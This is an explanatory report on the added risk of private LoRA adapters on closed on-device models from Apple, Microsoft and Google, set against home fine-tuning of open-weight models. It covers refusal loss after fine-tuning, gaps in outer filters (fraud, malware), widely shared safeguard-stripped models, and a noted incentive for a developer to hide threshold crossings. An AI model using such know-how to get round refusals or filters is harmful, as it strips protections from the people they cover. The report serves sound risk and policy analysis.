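# Marginal risk of private adapters on closed on-device models, compared with local fine-tuning of open-weight models

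## What is being compared?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by applying a very large set of numbers, called weights, to what a user types. An adapter is a much smaller set of numbers that someone trains separately and adds to the model to change how it behaves. An adapter is private if the company that developed the model can see neither the adapter nor the examples used to train it.

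Some phones and computers now come with a built-in language model, and the model's developer could let users train private adapters on it. This training may make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. But anyone can already download a capable open-weight model and fine-tune it at home, which may have the same effect. The question is how much risk private adapters add beyond the risk that home fine-tuning already poses. Nobody appears to have measured this directly, so most of the argument has to rely on evidence that researchers collected for other reasons.

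### Two ways to get a model that writes like you

In an invented example, Ruth writes a newsletter and wants a model that drafts in her voice. She has about eight hundred old issues and emails for it to learn from, which is a realistic amount. Apple's guide for app makers, *Foundation Models adapter training*, puts the need at 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and lists a "specific style" among the reasons to train an adapter. Each example pairs a prompt with a response, so Ruth's would pair a short brief (tell subscribers that the March issue is late) with what she wrote.

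On the first route, she uses the model that came with her phone. She opens a settings screen, points it at the folder and leaves the phone charging overnight. In the morning the model writes more like her, and neither her emails nor the adapter has left the device. Real tools have been less convenient. Apple's ran on a Mac or Linux machine, not on the phone, and an answer in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that support for adapters ended with version 27 of the operating systems. Training on the device itself is technically possible, though. Swift Package Registry, a catalogue of code for Apple's programming language, lists a third-party package that does it with "no data leaving the machine".

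On the second route, Ruth downloads a model that its developer has published and trains it on her own computer. MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), an article from a university in Abu Dhabi, says that builders can start from any of many powerful open models, but that doing so is not necessarily easy. Ruth has to choose a model that fits in her computer's memory, install a training library, put her emails into the right format, run a script and load the result into a program where she can type to it. If all of this works, she has roughly what the phone would have given her.

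### Weights, refusals and filters

On both routes, Ruth fine-tunes a model, which means she trains a finished model further on new examples. The developer has already done the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning starts from the developer's weights and adjusts them slightly.

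An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Open source is a stricter label that normally requires the training code and data as well. Other models are usually called closed, but that term covers several levels of access. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels and count the first four as closed: no outside access, access through an app, access through code, and access through code with the option to fine-tune. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments treat open-weight models, also argues that dividing models into "open" and "closed" is too crude.

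The model in Ruth's phone fits none of the seven levels well. Its weights are stored on her phone and run on its chip, as with an open-weight model. But the developer doesn't publish the weights for general use, and she can do with them only what the phone's software permits, which makes this a closed on-device model. The closest level is probably the fourth, where customers fine-tune a closed model, although Ruth's training runs on her phone instead of the company's servers. According to the programmer's guide *MLX on Apple Silicon*, users of an open model own the base model, the training process and the result, while users of Apple's were adapting a model they could not see.

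Nobody can recall an open-weight model once copies are out, whereas a phone maker can drop its adapter training tool from the next version of its software, as Apple did.

A refusal is a model's reply declining a request, such as one for instructions to build a bomb. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly by fine-tuning them on demonstrations and on human ratings of their answers. This tendency is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and general knowledge, so later training can disrupt it. A refusal loss is a drop in refusals of harmful requests after fine-tuning. The person doing the fine-tuning may want this loss or may not know it has happened.

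An outer filter is a separate classifier, a program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. It screens the prompt before the model receives it, the reply before the user does, or both. Adapters don't change this filter. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2025) describes such guardrails on both the input and output of Apple's on-device model. If Ruth's adapter makes the model more likely to explain how to poison someone, a filter on the phone may still block the answer. On her home computer, no filter runs unless she installs one, and she can delete it at any time.

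### How a small adapter changes a large model

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, so each fine-tuned version has to be stored as a full-size copy. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and takes up 350 gigabytes for each fine-tuned version. The paper introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as an alternative, and this has since become the usual way to train an adapter.

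A model keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

W' is the matrix that the model effectively uses when the adapter is on. B and A are two thin matrices, and training changes only these. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The number r is the rank, a small number chosen before training. The constant α sets how strongly BA counts, and dividing α by r reduces the readjustment needed when trying a different rank. B contains only zeros at the start of training, so BA is also zero and the model behaves as it did without the adapter.

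A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix holds 2,048 × 2,048 = 4,194,304 numbers. At rank 32, the rank in Apple's toolkit, B and A each hold 2,048 × 32 = 65,536, so the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers for this matrix, about 3% of the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count, which in the notation used here is r(d + k) for the adapter against d × k for the original matrix. The adapter's share shrinks as matrices grow or the rank drops. At 4,096 by 4,096 and rank 8, it is about 0.4%.

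This saving limits the changes an adapter can make to W. At rank 32, every column of the correction has to be a blend of the same 32 columns. Hu and colleagues expected this limit to matter rarely because they assumed that the change a new task calls for is itself simple. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, where the full rank was 12,288. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's study of the method, starts from a similar intuition that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to record what a model learned from a megabit of examples. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a tutorial from the main site for sharing open-weight models, the study found that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation.

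LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning can perform equally well on a task without producing the same model. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices the two methods produce and found very different structure in them. Some care is therefore needed in applying results on refusals from fully fine-tuned models to adapters, or vice versa. Ruth can use either method at home if her computer is powerful enough, but on the phone she is limited to whatever the tool offers.

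The small size explains why a phone maker might consider such a tool. With rank 4, and adapters on only two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the storage for each customised GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions then took about 354 gigabytes in all, compared with 35 terabytes for full copies. Training memory also fell, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the software keeps running averages for every number it can change, and it was changing far fewer. A developer can put the same base model on every phone and let each owner keep a small adapter file. Removing the file restores the original model. Someone who has open weights can also add BA into W permanently and share the whole altered model as a single file.

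### What "uninspectable" covers

People who call private adapters uninspectable may be referring to the examples that Ruth trained on, the adapter's weights, or the conversations that she later has with the adapted model. One of these could be open to inspection even if the others are not.

An adapter can be visible while its training data stays hidden. In federated learning, for example, many devices train on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a central server. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reviews LoRA methods for this. Something similar could happen with Apple's toolkit, since app makers could store their finished adapters on their own servers or on Apple's. If they used Apple's servers, Apple held the adapter but not necessarily the examples used to train it.

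The reverse is possible too. Ruth could train only on back issues that anyone can read on her website and keep the adapter to herself. A developer who had the adapter file could not tell what it does by reading its numbers, of which there are 131,072 for a single matrix, and would have to load it into the model and test the outputs.

Conversations are separate from the data and the adapter, so a developer that had checked both would still not know what Ruth types later. Her conversations can be checked, though, because an outer filter on the phone can screen every word without the developer seeing any of it.

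In the fully private version of the first route, the phone's developer doesn't learn what Ruth trained on, what she produced or what she asks the model. A company that publishes open weights doesn't learn these things either, unless she chooses to tell it. Secrecy alone therefore can't make the phone worse than the home computer. If there is a difference here, it is that the phone's developer built the training tool and could have chosen to see more.

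### The dispute

Those who consider the added risk negligible argue from marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. They think this baseline, the situation without the release, is already bad. Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. The think tank CFG adds, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that altering open-weight models takes little expertise or money, and that thousands of versions with the safeguards removed are available on Hugging Face. CFG means this as a warning about open weights, but it also supports this argument. Someone who wants a model that never refuses can download one without fine-tuning anything, and it may well be larger and more capable than any model a phone can hold. On this view, a locked-down phone tool would protect nobody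 and would deprive people like Ruth of something useful.

The other side looks at who would use the tool. Anyone with a decent computer and a free weekend can fine-tune an open-weight model, but most people never do. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or the incentive to strip safeguards from such a model, and that when hosting sites take a model down, this is a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, even though copies survive elsewhere. If small obstacles stop people, a button on a phone that removes nearly all of them will let more people in. Some of those who press it will want a model that refuses less. Others will be like Ruth, who wanted help with her newsletter, would never have touched a training script, and may end up with a weakened model without knowing it. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases,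 each of which looks acceptable against the one before, can add up to a substantial rise in total risk.

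## What have developers let people train on closed on-device models?

No phone or computer maker appears to offer a tool like the one Ruth uses in the example, which lets a phone's owner train an adapter from a settings screen. Apple and Microsoft have come closest by letting app makers train adapters for the language models built into their devices, although Apple withdrew its tool in 2026. Google trains adapters for the model in its phones but doesn't seem to let outsiders add their own. How much each company can see depends on where the training runs, who stores the finished adapter and which software runs the model afterwards.

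### Adapters from the model's own developer

Closed on-device models often use adapters already. Apple trains separate adapters for individual features of Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI functions in its products, and includes safety examples in their training data. Apple also cut the storage for each of the model's weights from 16 bits to 2 to make the model small enough for a phone. This made the model slightly worse, so Apple trained an adapter to recover some of the lost quality.

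Google does something similar with Gemini Nano, the language model in its Pixel phones. *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025) explains that Google tests the model in each supported language, using human raters, other language models and statistical measures. Google then decides whether a feature such as summarising or proofreading needs its own LoRA adapter. If so, it trains one and ships it with the feature. App makers can call the feature from their apps but have no part in the training.

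In both cases, the company that trained the model's refusals also has the adapter and its training data, and can test the model and adapter together before release, so the worry about private adapters doesn't arise.

In *LoRA in AI Core*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the owner of a Pixel 9 asks how to load their own adapter. A Google guide had shown a LoRA component inside AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, but the poster couldn't find a way for an app to use it. Nobody replied. Google may have added an interface since, although Chang and colleagues mention only adapters that Google trains.

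### Apple's toolkit for app makers

In 2025, Apple began letting outside developers train adapters for its on-device model, which has about three billion weights. But it warned that adapters had "steep requirements" and advised developers to try better prompts first.

To train an adapter, an app maker had to join Apple's developer programme, accept the toolkit's terms and download the toolkit. It included a copy of the model, because training an adapter requires running the model it will modify. Developers who downloaded the toolkit therefore had the weights of a closed model on their own computers, where they could load them with Python code.

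The next step was to collect examples. Apple suggested 5,000 or more for a complex task, while 100 to 1,000 might be enough for Ruth's newsletter. Training required a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 32 gigabytes of memory, or a Linux machine with a graphics processor. The memory requirement seems not to have been strict. In *Training Custom Adapters*, an app developer describes training an adapter in about 69 minutes on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes. The developer used play scripts that came with the toolkit as examples, and the adapted model learned to lay out scenes in the same format.

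All of this happened on the app maker's own machine, so Apple received neither the examples nor, at this stage, the adapter. Apple's data format had optional fields meant to improve safety, but its guide describes no check on what the examples contained. App makers could also rewrite the training code. The only part Apple told them not to change was the code that packages the finished adapter, because changing it would make the adapter incompatible with the model.

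The finished adapter took up about 160 megabytes, roughly a fifth as much as the model, whose three billion weights at 2 bits each come to about 750 megabytes. If the adapter uses 16 bits for each number, which is a common choice, it contains only about 80 million numbers, or just under 3% as many as the model. That percentage agrees with the share worked out earlier for a single matrix at rank 32.

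The toolkit included a script for testing the adapted model on the same computer. Apple asked app makers to evaluate their adapters for safety as well as quality but left them to decide how. The replies app makers saw when testing with this script were probably unfiltered. According to Apple, the guardrails are part of the Foundation Models framework, the software through which apps use the model, and the script ran the model in Python without that framework. *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Reference*, a third-party guide, similarly separates the Python tools for building an adapter from the software that loads it on a device.

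An app maker could also test the adapter on a phone without asking Apple. In the Apple forum thread *Adapter Problem*, a developer reports that an adapter worked when the app loaded it from a file on a real device. The developer had trouble only when trying to deliver it through TestFlight, Apple's service for trial versions of apps.

To distribute an adapter, the app maker had to request and receive an Apple entitlement, which is permission for a developer account to use a particular function. Apple's guide mentions no safety test that the adapter had to pass first. Each user's device then downloaded the copy of the adapter that matched its version of the model, either from the app maker's server or from Apple's.

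When someone used the app, the adapted model ran on their device behind the guardrails. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, the guardrails vary with the user's language and region. Apple didn't have to see the conversation, but the app maker could see it, because the app sent the prompt, received the reply, and could pass both on to a server.

### Apple's withdrawal and what it offers now

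Around 10 June 2026, someone whose company already used custom adapters in its apps asked about a new toolkit on Apple's developer forum, wanting to plan for version 27 of the operating systems. Apple's staff apologised and replied in the thread, *Adapter Training Toolkit*, that support was ending. Apple gave no reason there or in the note it added to its toolkit page.

In late August 2026, Apple still offered the last toolkit for download, but only for version 26 of its operating systems. People who haven't updated their phones can presumably keep using adapters. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel*, a reference page for programmers, now lists a general version of the on-device model and versions for particular uses, such as tagging content, but no option to attach an adapter.

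App makers who want a customised model can use a different model instead of Apple's. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* introduces Core AI, software for running an app maker's own model on the device. Apple has also opened the Foundation Models framework to other companies' models, including Claude and Gemini.

In *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), a question-and-answer session at Apple's developer conference, the company's engineers advised app makers to start with the built-in model, then try the larger one on Apple's servers. If neither was good enough, they could bring an open-source model through Core AI. Core AI only runs models, so app makers have to train them with something else. For training on the device itself, one engineer suggested MLX, Apple's open library for machine learning.

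The panel in Apple's *Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), another session at the conference, suggested fine-tuning an open model from a site such as Hugging Face and moving the result into an app. One engineer said MLX's tools already work with more than 10,000 models from Hugging Face.

This is Ruth's second route, but with an easier last step. Apple doesn't need to see the app maker's training data, and it holds a copy of the new weights only if the app maker distributes them through Apple. The guardrails are a setting of Apple's model, so an app maker who uses a different model probably has to supply a filter or go without one.

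App makers can therefore still put privately trained models on iPhones despite Apple's decision. Those who switch from adapters to an open model may even have less protection than before, because Apple's filter would have covered the adapted model. Others may have stopped customising models. There seem to be no public figures on how many app makers used adapters or what they did next, so it's hard to tell whether the withdrawal raised or lowered the overall risk.

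### Microsoft's adapters for Phi Silica

Phi Silica is a small language model that runs on Windows PCs. Microsoft has let app makers train adapters for it, but the training runs on Microsoft's servers instead of on the app maker's computer.

Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* recommends at least a few thousand examples, each a short exchange between a user and the model. The app maker splits these into a training file and a smaller test file, then starts a job from a code editor. The job runs in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, under the app maker's own subscription. It uses a data-centre graphics processor, so the app maker doesn't need a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory. The job usually takes 45 to 60 minutes and produces a downloadable adapter.

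This is convenient, but the examples leave the app maker's machine. Microsoft states that neither it nor other customers can access the training data. App makers have to trust this statement, whereas Apple's toolkit kept the data on their own computers. In the statement, Microsoft doesn't mention the finished adapter, which the Azure job creates and stores until someone downloads it.

Training data can leak through the adapter too. Microsoft warns that a badly fine-tuned model may repeat its training examples word for word, and tells customers to remove personal details first. If an app maker trained an adapter on its support emails and shipped it with an app, the app could repeat sentences from those emails to some users, even if Microsoft never saw the emails.

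Microsoft also warns that a fine-tuned model can pick up harmful content from its examples, lose some of its general abilities and become harder to explain. It doesn't specifically warn that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken refusals, the risk that matters most for someone like Ruth.

Once the app maker has the adapter, they can load it into Phi Silica with a few lines of code, and the adapted model runs on the user's PC. Microsoft says it doesn't receive prompts or replies while the model runs, and neither does anyone else. The app itself receives both, as on the iPhone, and Microsoft advises app makers not to record them without the user's consent.

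Phi Silica also has a filter outside the model that checks prompts and replies for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. App makers can make it stricter or looser for each category, but Microsoft says Windows blocks content at the highest severity level regardless of these settings. Adapted models run through the same Windows software, so the filter presumably covers them too.

An adapter could expose existing gaps in the filter. Instructions for writing a computer virus don't clearly belong to any of the four categories, so if an adapter weakened the model's own refusal, the filter might not catch the reply. Microsoft acknowledges that filtering reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk from people who try to trick the model. Outsiders can't easily judge how large the remaining risk is, because Microsoft has published no evaluation figures for Phi Silica.

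Microsoft classes Phi Silica as a limited access feature, so app makers need special authorisation or a token to use it. In May 2026, Microsoft still listed adapters among Phi Silica's features, although the software for loading them was experimental. It is unclear whether Microsoft still offers them as of October.

Phi Silica has since become available on more PCs. Microsoft designed it for Copilot+ PCs, which contain a special chip for AI, and by June 2026 had extended it to ordinary PCs with a suitable graphics processor. Microsoft noted that having more users makes harmful use more likely. It named two features, related to speed and prompt length, that the ordinary PCs lack, but didn't say whether those PCs support adapters.

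### Training by ordinary users

The tools from Apple and Microsoft are meant for app developers who can write code. People who use the resulting apps don't choose the training data and may not know that there is an adapter.

With enough determination, an amateur like Ruth could still have used Apple's toolkit. She could have joined the developer programme, borrowed a suitable Mac, trained an adapter on her back issues and loaded it into a small test app on her own phone. She wouldn't have needed an entitlement, because she wasn't distributing anything, and Apple would have seen neither her emails nor the adapter. Of these products, Apple's toolkit comes closest to offering a fully private adapter on a closed model. But using it would probably have taken her at least as much work as fine-tuning an open-weight model, and she would also have had to write an app.

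An app maker could in principle have done this work for her by collecting her writing through its app, training an adapter on a server and sending it to her phone. The adapter would then have been private from Apple but not from the app maker, which would have had all her data.

An Apple engineer has suggested personal adapters in passing. In the session where Apple's engineers discussed fine-tuning open models, someone asked how an app could generate profile pictures to suit each user. The engineer suggested training "a very small adapter per user", and a colleague pointed out that Apple's adapters didn't work with image generators. Apple was ending its support for adapters at the time, and there is no sign that the suggestion reflects a plan.

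The same panel mainly advised developers to personalise without training. Apple's engineers suggested that an app could extract useful information about the user and put it in the prompt. Ruth could paste in a few old newsletters and ask for something similar. But in iOS 27, Apple's on-device model can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time (roughly 3,000 English words), including its reply. She could include perhaps three or four of her eight hundred issues, which might be enough for the model to copy her tone but not to learn much about her subjects.

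The table compares the real cases with the invented tool on Ruth's phone.

| Case | Who can see the training data | Who can see the adapter | Who can see prompts and replies | Outer filter | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's adapters for Gemini Nano | Google | Google | The user and the app | Up to Google | In use in 2025 |
| Apple's toolkit | The app maker | The app maker, and Apple if it stores the adapter | The user and the app | Apple's guardrails | Ended with version 27 |
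| An app maker's own model through Core AI | The app maker | The app maker, and Apple if it distributes the weights | The user and the app | Probably only if the app maker adds one | On offer in 2026 |
| Microsoft's adapters for Phi Silica | The app maker; Microsoft processes the data but states that it has no access | The app maker; Microsoft's servers create it | The user and the app | Microsoft's, partly adjustable | On offer in May 2026, unclear since |
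| Ruth's phone (invented) | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth | Whatever the phone's developer builds in | No such product found |

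## How is marginal risk worked out, and against which baseline?

Even with full figures on who used Apple's adapters, people could disagree about whether the toolkit added risk, because they might compare it with different baselines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for making such comparisons for open-weight models. The steps are based on a computer security method in which analysts list who might attack a system and how. They also work for private adapters, with small changes.

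### The six steps

The analyst first identifies a threat by naming one kind of harm, who would cause it and what resources they have. In an invented example, Derek has no technical training and wants to send scam emails to pensioners. His phone's model refuses to write them, so he trains a private adapter until it does. A criminal gang with its own programmers would need a separate analysis, because it has other options.

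The next step is to assess the existing risk, which is how much of this harm happens without the new tool. People already write scam emails by hand, and Derek could get them from an open-weight model.

The analyst then lists the existing defences. Fraud is a crime, and email providers filter out suspicious messages. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these filters can catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it. The phone may also have an outer filter, but one like Microsoft's, which has no category for fraud, might not flag a polite email about an unpaid bill.

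The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only after that, asking whether more people would send scams if their phones had this tool, or whether the same people would send more convincing ones. Real cases would help, but there are none to study because no phone maker appears to offer such a tool.

The analyst then considers how easy the new risk is to defend against. A phone maker has options that the publisher of an open-weight model lacks. It can improve the outer filter, restrict what the training tool accepts or, like Apple, withdraw the tool.

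Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. An analysis of Derek's case might assume that the phone's model stays weaker than the best open-weight models, that he can't switch off the filter, and that fine-tuning at home doesn't become as easy as fine-tuning on a phone. Any of these assumptions could stop being true within a year or two.

Kapoor and colleagues deal only with intentional misuse, so their steps don't cover Ruth, who may weaken her model without knowing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, classes this as an accident, which it treats as a separate type of risk. An analyst could still follow the six steps for Ruth but would have to start with an accident instead of an attacker. For example, her teenage son might borrow the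 phone, ask how to starve himself without anyone noticing, and get an answer the original model would have refused to give.

### Earlier studies and two worked examples

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of open-weight models against the steps they set out. Each study covered a different kind of misuse: targeted scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of people who hadn't consented, and child sexual abuse material. They found six of the seven analyses incomplete. They conclude only that these studies didn't show on their own that open-weight models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. They think the debate had been so heated partly because researchers had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

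They then analysed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had other tools, and defenders could use the new models too and had better access to the systems they were protecting. This judgement dates from early 2024 and may no longer hold. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that one of its upcoming models may have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks.

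They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People could already make these images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 using older techniques. But people could fine-tune open-weight image models to depict a specific person. Once someone had shared a fine-tuned model, others could use it without any expertise, often on an iPhone or a MacBook.

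Fake images are a reason not to dismiss the risk from private adapters just because people can already fine-tune models at home. People with enough skill could already make convincing fakes in Photoshop, but the risk still rose considerably when making them became easier. Private adapters may save less effort than that, because text models that never refuse are already available to download.

Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their steps aren't enough to decide whether to release a model, because the steps leave out the benefits. A phone maker that found a small added risk would still have to weigh it against what people like Ruth would gain from the tool.

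### What to compare the phone with

Kapoor and colleagues note that an analyst can measure marginal risk against a hypothetical baseline, such as a more restricted release, as well as against the present situation. For private adapters, there are three obvious candidates for the baseline.

One baseline is the same phone with no personalisation. Every scam email that Derek's adapted model writes then counts as added harm if the original model would have refused to write it. A phone maker can use this comparison to see how much less safe its product becomes when it adds the tool, which a school would also want to know before allowing the tool on its pupils' phones. But the comparison doesn't show whether the world would be safer without the tool, because Derek might have used something else.

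Another baseline is fine-tuning on the developer's servers, where the developer checks the training data, the finished adapter or both. Derek and Ruth can personalise a model in either case, so the comparison shows how much risk comes from keeping the training private. The answer depends on how good the checks are. If they would have missed Derek's training examples, moving the training to his phone adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that a closed release is safer, since its safeguards may not work well. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the model's fine-tuning service, but add that a provider can detect such an attack and withdraw access.

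The remaining baseline is local fine-tuning of open-weight models, which people can do today. This comparison shows whether withholding the phone tool would prevent any harm. If Derek would use an open-weight model instead, withholding the tool prevents nothing. If he would give up, it prevents all the scams he would have written with the phone, except any he then writes by hand.

Two people who agree on every fact about private adapters can still disagree about the added risk if one compares the adapted phone with an unadapted phone and the other compares it with a home computer that can fine-tune an open-weight model.

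Ruth would never have fine-tuned a model at home. Without the phone's tool, she would have kept using the original model, so the added risk in her case is the same whether the baseline is home fine-tuning or a phone without the tool. The availability of open-weight models reduces the added risk only for people who would have used them.

### A formula for the added harm

A simple model shows how this works. For each group of users:

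Added harm = N × h × (c − s)

N is the number of people in the group who use the built-in tool and end up with a model that has lost its refusals, whether or not they wanted that.

The letter h stands for the harm each of them would be expected to cause with an open-weight model that never refuses. It is an average, so it can be small even if a few people in the group would do serious damage.

The letter c is the harm that someone could do with the adapted phone model, with the phone's filters in place, divided by the harm they could do with the open-weight model. It is one if the two are equally dangerous, and more than one only if the phone's model is more dangerous. It is close to zero if the phone's model is too weak to be of use or its filter blocks almost everything harmful.

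The substitution share, s, is the fraction of the group who, without the phone tool, would have used an open-weight model altered not to refuse requests, whether they trained it themselves or downloaded one that someone else had altered.

The formula calculates the added harm by subtracting the total harm without the tool from the total harm with it. With the tool, N people each cause harm of h × c, for a total of N × h × c. Without it, a fraction s of them use an open-weight model and each cause harm of h, for a total of N × h × s. The formula assumes that the others cause no harm of this kind.

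The result is negative if s is larger than c. Suppose a group consists of people like Derek, nearly all of them determined enough to find an open-weight model. If they settle for the phone tool, which offers a weaker model behind a filter, they do less harm than they would have done otherwise. The benefit disappears if the filter frustrates them and they download an open-weight model after all.

For people like Ruth, s is close to zero because hardly any of them would have used a model that doesn't refuse requests. The added harm is then positive even if the phone's model is weak. Each person may be very unlikely to cause harm, which would make h small, but there could be many of them.

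Whether the tool adds or removes harm therefore depends on c and s, while N and h determine how much. The common argument that "anyone can already do this at home" does not establish s, which depends on what people would actually do rather than what they are able to do. Another common argument, that the phone's model is weaker than an open-weight model, shows only that c is below one. The tool still adds harm unless s is at least as large as c.

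The same approach works for the other two baselines. Comparing the adapted phone with an unadapted one amounts to setting s to zero for everyone, so the result cannot be negative. To compare the adapted phone with fine-tuning on the developer's servers, an analyst would subtract the harm that got past the developer's checks.

The formula also treats everyone in a group as equally dangerous. But the people who would seek out an open-weight model may be the ones who intend the most harm. If so, the formula underestimates the harm that would occur without the tool and overestimates the harm the tool adds. Splitting the group into smaller ones would reduce this error.

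It also misses changes over time. Derek might learn from his phone that training can remove refusals, then try the same thing with a larger model at home. Adding up the groups can also hide changes in who gets hurt. If the tool led to fewer serious scams by determined criminals but more accidents in families like Ruth's, the net change in harm might be close to zero.

To use the formula, researchers would first have to measure c and s for private adapters.

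### Marginal risk in developers' safety policies

Some leading AI developers already use marginal risk in their safety policies, although these policies cover much worse harms than Derek's scams. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, such as the death or serious injury of thousands of people. It requires strong safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability, for example one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon.

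OpenAI may adjust these safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would increase the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

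A phone maker could apply the same conditions to private adapters. With an outer filter on the phone, it could probably stay more protective than the alternative easily. Showing that the tool didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk would be much harder, since that depends on c and s.

OpenAI also lists allowing fine-tuning among the changes that can require a new safety assessment. This applies only if the model could plausibly reach one of the framework's danger thresholds, and a model small enough to run on a phone probably couldn't.

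The clause may not last, because Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. No new version appears to be public yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or release. It also says OpenAI has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

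Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives more weight to what competitors do. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could force the company into expensive safety measures or even a pause.

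Under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has developed one, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes that it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. It doesn't promise to pause in other situations, although Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to do so.

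The promise about having a lead may soon matter. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November financial filing in which Anthropic says it has met this threshold. Anthropic based this claim on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The promise would still apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

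Anthropic also has rules for its own use of marginal risk arguments. If industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk that others already pose, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If this argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve its risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

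In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic no longer commits to holding back potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first.

A phone maker could follow Anthropic's example by publishing absolute figures as well as comparisons. If it told customers only that its adapted models were safer than altered open-weight models, a customer like Ruth might not realise that her phone had become less safe.

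### When each release raises the baseline

If developers compare each release with whatever is already available, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a phone maker introduces private adapters with a strict outer filter. A competitor then offers the same tool with a slightly looser filter and correctly says that the difference is small. Another company matches the looser filter but uses a slightly more capable model. After several more steps like these, phones could be much riskier than before anyone offered adapters, even though every company had found that it was adding very little risk.

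The formula has the same weakness if s includes people who would have switched to another phone's tool. Suppose two companies offer identical tools. Each can truthfully say that its own tool adds almost no harm, because most of its users would have switched to the other's. But the two tools together could still add a lot of harm, which the calculation misses. Whether users' willingness to switch excuses either company is a separate moral question.

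Tse and colleagues, like Bengio and colleagues before them, are concerned that small increases in risk across many releases can add up to a large one. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian news article, reports a similar fear among some observers that Anthropic's policy could let risk rise gradually without any single event setting off an alarm.

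One answer is to fix the baseline at a particular date, so that later releases don't change it. OpenAI judges whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons similarly uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023.

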